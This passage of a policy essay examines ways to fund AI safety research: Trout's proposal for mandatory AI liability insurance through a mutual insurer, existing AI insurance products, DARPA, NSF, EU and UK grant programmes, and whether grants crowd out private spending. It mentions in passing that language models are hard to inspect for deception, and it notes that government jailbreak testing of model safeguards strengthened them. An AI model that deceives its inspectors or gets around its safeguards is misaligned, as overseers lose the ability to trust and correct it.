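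Insurers for the more promising design would be hard to find. Based on conversations in the industry, Trout thinks a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would then cost $18–30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at the typical rates for cyber insurance, 0.05–0.5%. He expects no ordinary insurer to offer cover well above $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the developers refuse.

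Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases part of its price on what the inspectors find. Trout also cites broader research on insurance, which finds that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. His opponents cite insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, or helped clients meet requirements superficially and hide information.

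Language models are harder to inspect than reactors, which weakens the nuclear comparison. An inspector knows what a sound cooling system looks like, and a reactor changes slowly. There is no equally dependable way to inspect a language model for deception, and developers may replace the model within months. An insurer might respond by paying for better inspection methods, which would help interpretability, or by asking for the reports that companies already write.

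A monopoly could also discourage some research under a negligence rule. The insurer can save money when it prevents accidents, but also when courts don't find its clients careless. So it might prefer not to fund research that would raise the industry's standard of care, since a higher standard could make more of its clients liable. For this reason Trout recommends combining a mandate with strict liability.

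### What insurers sell today

Trout names four start-ups (Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Testudo and AiShelter) and two established insurers (Chubb and Munich Re) with products for AI risks. These products cover only small and medium accidents, where he thinks a mandate is least useful. Ordinary business insurance may cover less than it used to. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

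Some of the new insurance policies reward robustness directly. When Armilla launched its cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, it said a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. To price this cover, the insurer has to test the model first and judge how likely it is to get worse in use. A client with a more stable model should pay less. But the policy covers a fall in performance, so a chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start would not trigger a payment. It rewards predictability more than accuracy, which may suit a business that wants to know how many errors to expect.

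No published evidence shows that insured models fail less often than uninsured ones, and Trout says it is too early to tell how the insurance products affect precautions. Comparing insured and uninsured models could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance. It would be better to compare the same company's error rate before and after an insurer made cover conditional on a test.

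### What public money has bought

Governments can also fund the research directly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has the longest record of doing so. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and funded about a dozen teams, including one at Oregon State University that received $6.5 million. The teams tested explanations on roughly 12,700 people. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The programme produced a public collection of software and data, but there is little evidence that companies use it in products.

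GARD, DARPA's programme on robustness against deception, has a better-documented link to industry. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of its teams, in what Intel called a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The programme supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's free software for attacking models and testing defences, and produced a testbed for comparing defences under the same conditions. Microsoft then built an attack tool, Counterfit, partly on IBM's toolbox. Any company can now use these tools. However, IBM had released the toolbox before GARD began, so some of this work would have happened without DARPA.

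The US National Science Foundation tried to avoid funding safety research that the market would supply anyway. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, run with money from the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance. In 2023 the foundation announced $10.9 million for the first projects. However, the rule also steers money away from research that companies could put straight into a product, so they may not adopt the results of the funded work without pressure from a regulator or an insurer.

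European programmes are of a similar size. In 2024 the EU set aside €15 million for research on explainable and robust AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which aims for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The Alignment Project, which AISI leads and which includes work on interpretability, had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Companies that contribute to a shared fund evidently want the research but may not want to pay for all of it themselves, as the argument about spillovers predicts. They may also like the publicity, and the sums are small for companies of their size.

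AISI's testing is probably the best example of public money changing a product, because developers have used its successful attacks to strengthen their safeguards. But the developers were also working on their defences, so AISI can't take sole credit for the fact that one jailbreak took 10 minutes and a later one took 7 hours. Grants for basic research rarely have such a direct effect on products.

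### Would companies have done it anyway?

To find out whether public funding attracts private investment or replaces it, economists compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences are probably due to the money. Sabrina Howell compared small companies that applied for US energy research grants in this way. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, so in that case public money attracted private investment. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI research on uncertainty, interpretability or robustness. Funders could make one possible by releasing anonymized scores for all applicants, including those they rejected.

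Grants are likely to affect large AI companies differently. The applicants Howell studied were small firms short of money, which could use a grant to build and test a prototype. A leading AI developer can afford a $6.5 million project if it wants the result, so a grant is more likely to replace its own spending. A grant to a university can support work that no company has chosen to do.

Research and legal duties can also reinforce each other. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP at a public university with help from government grants, and lenders already had a legal reason to want a tool like it. Conformal prediction is just as freely available, but no comparable rule requires a chatbot provider to tell users how often the chatbot is wrong.
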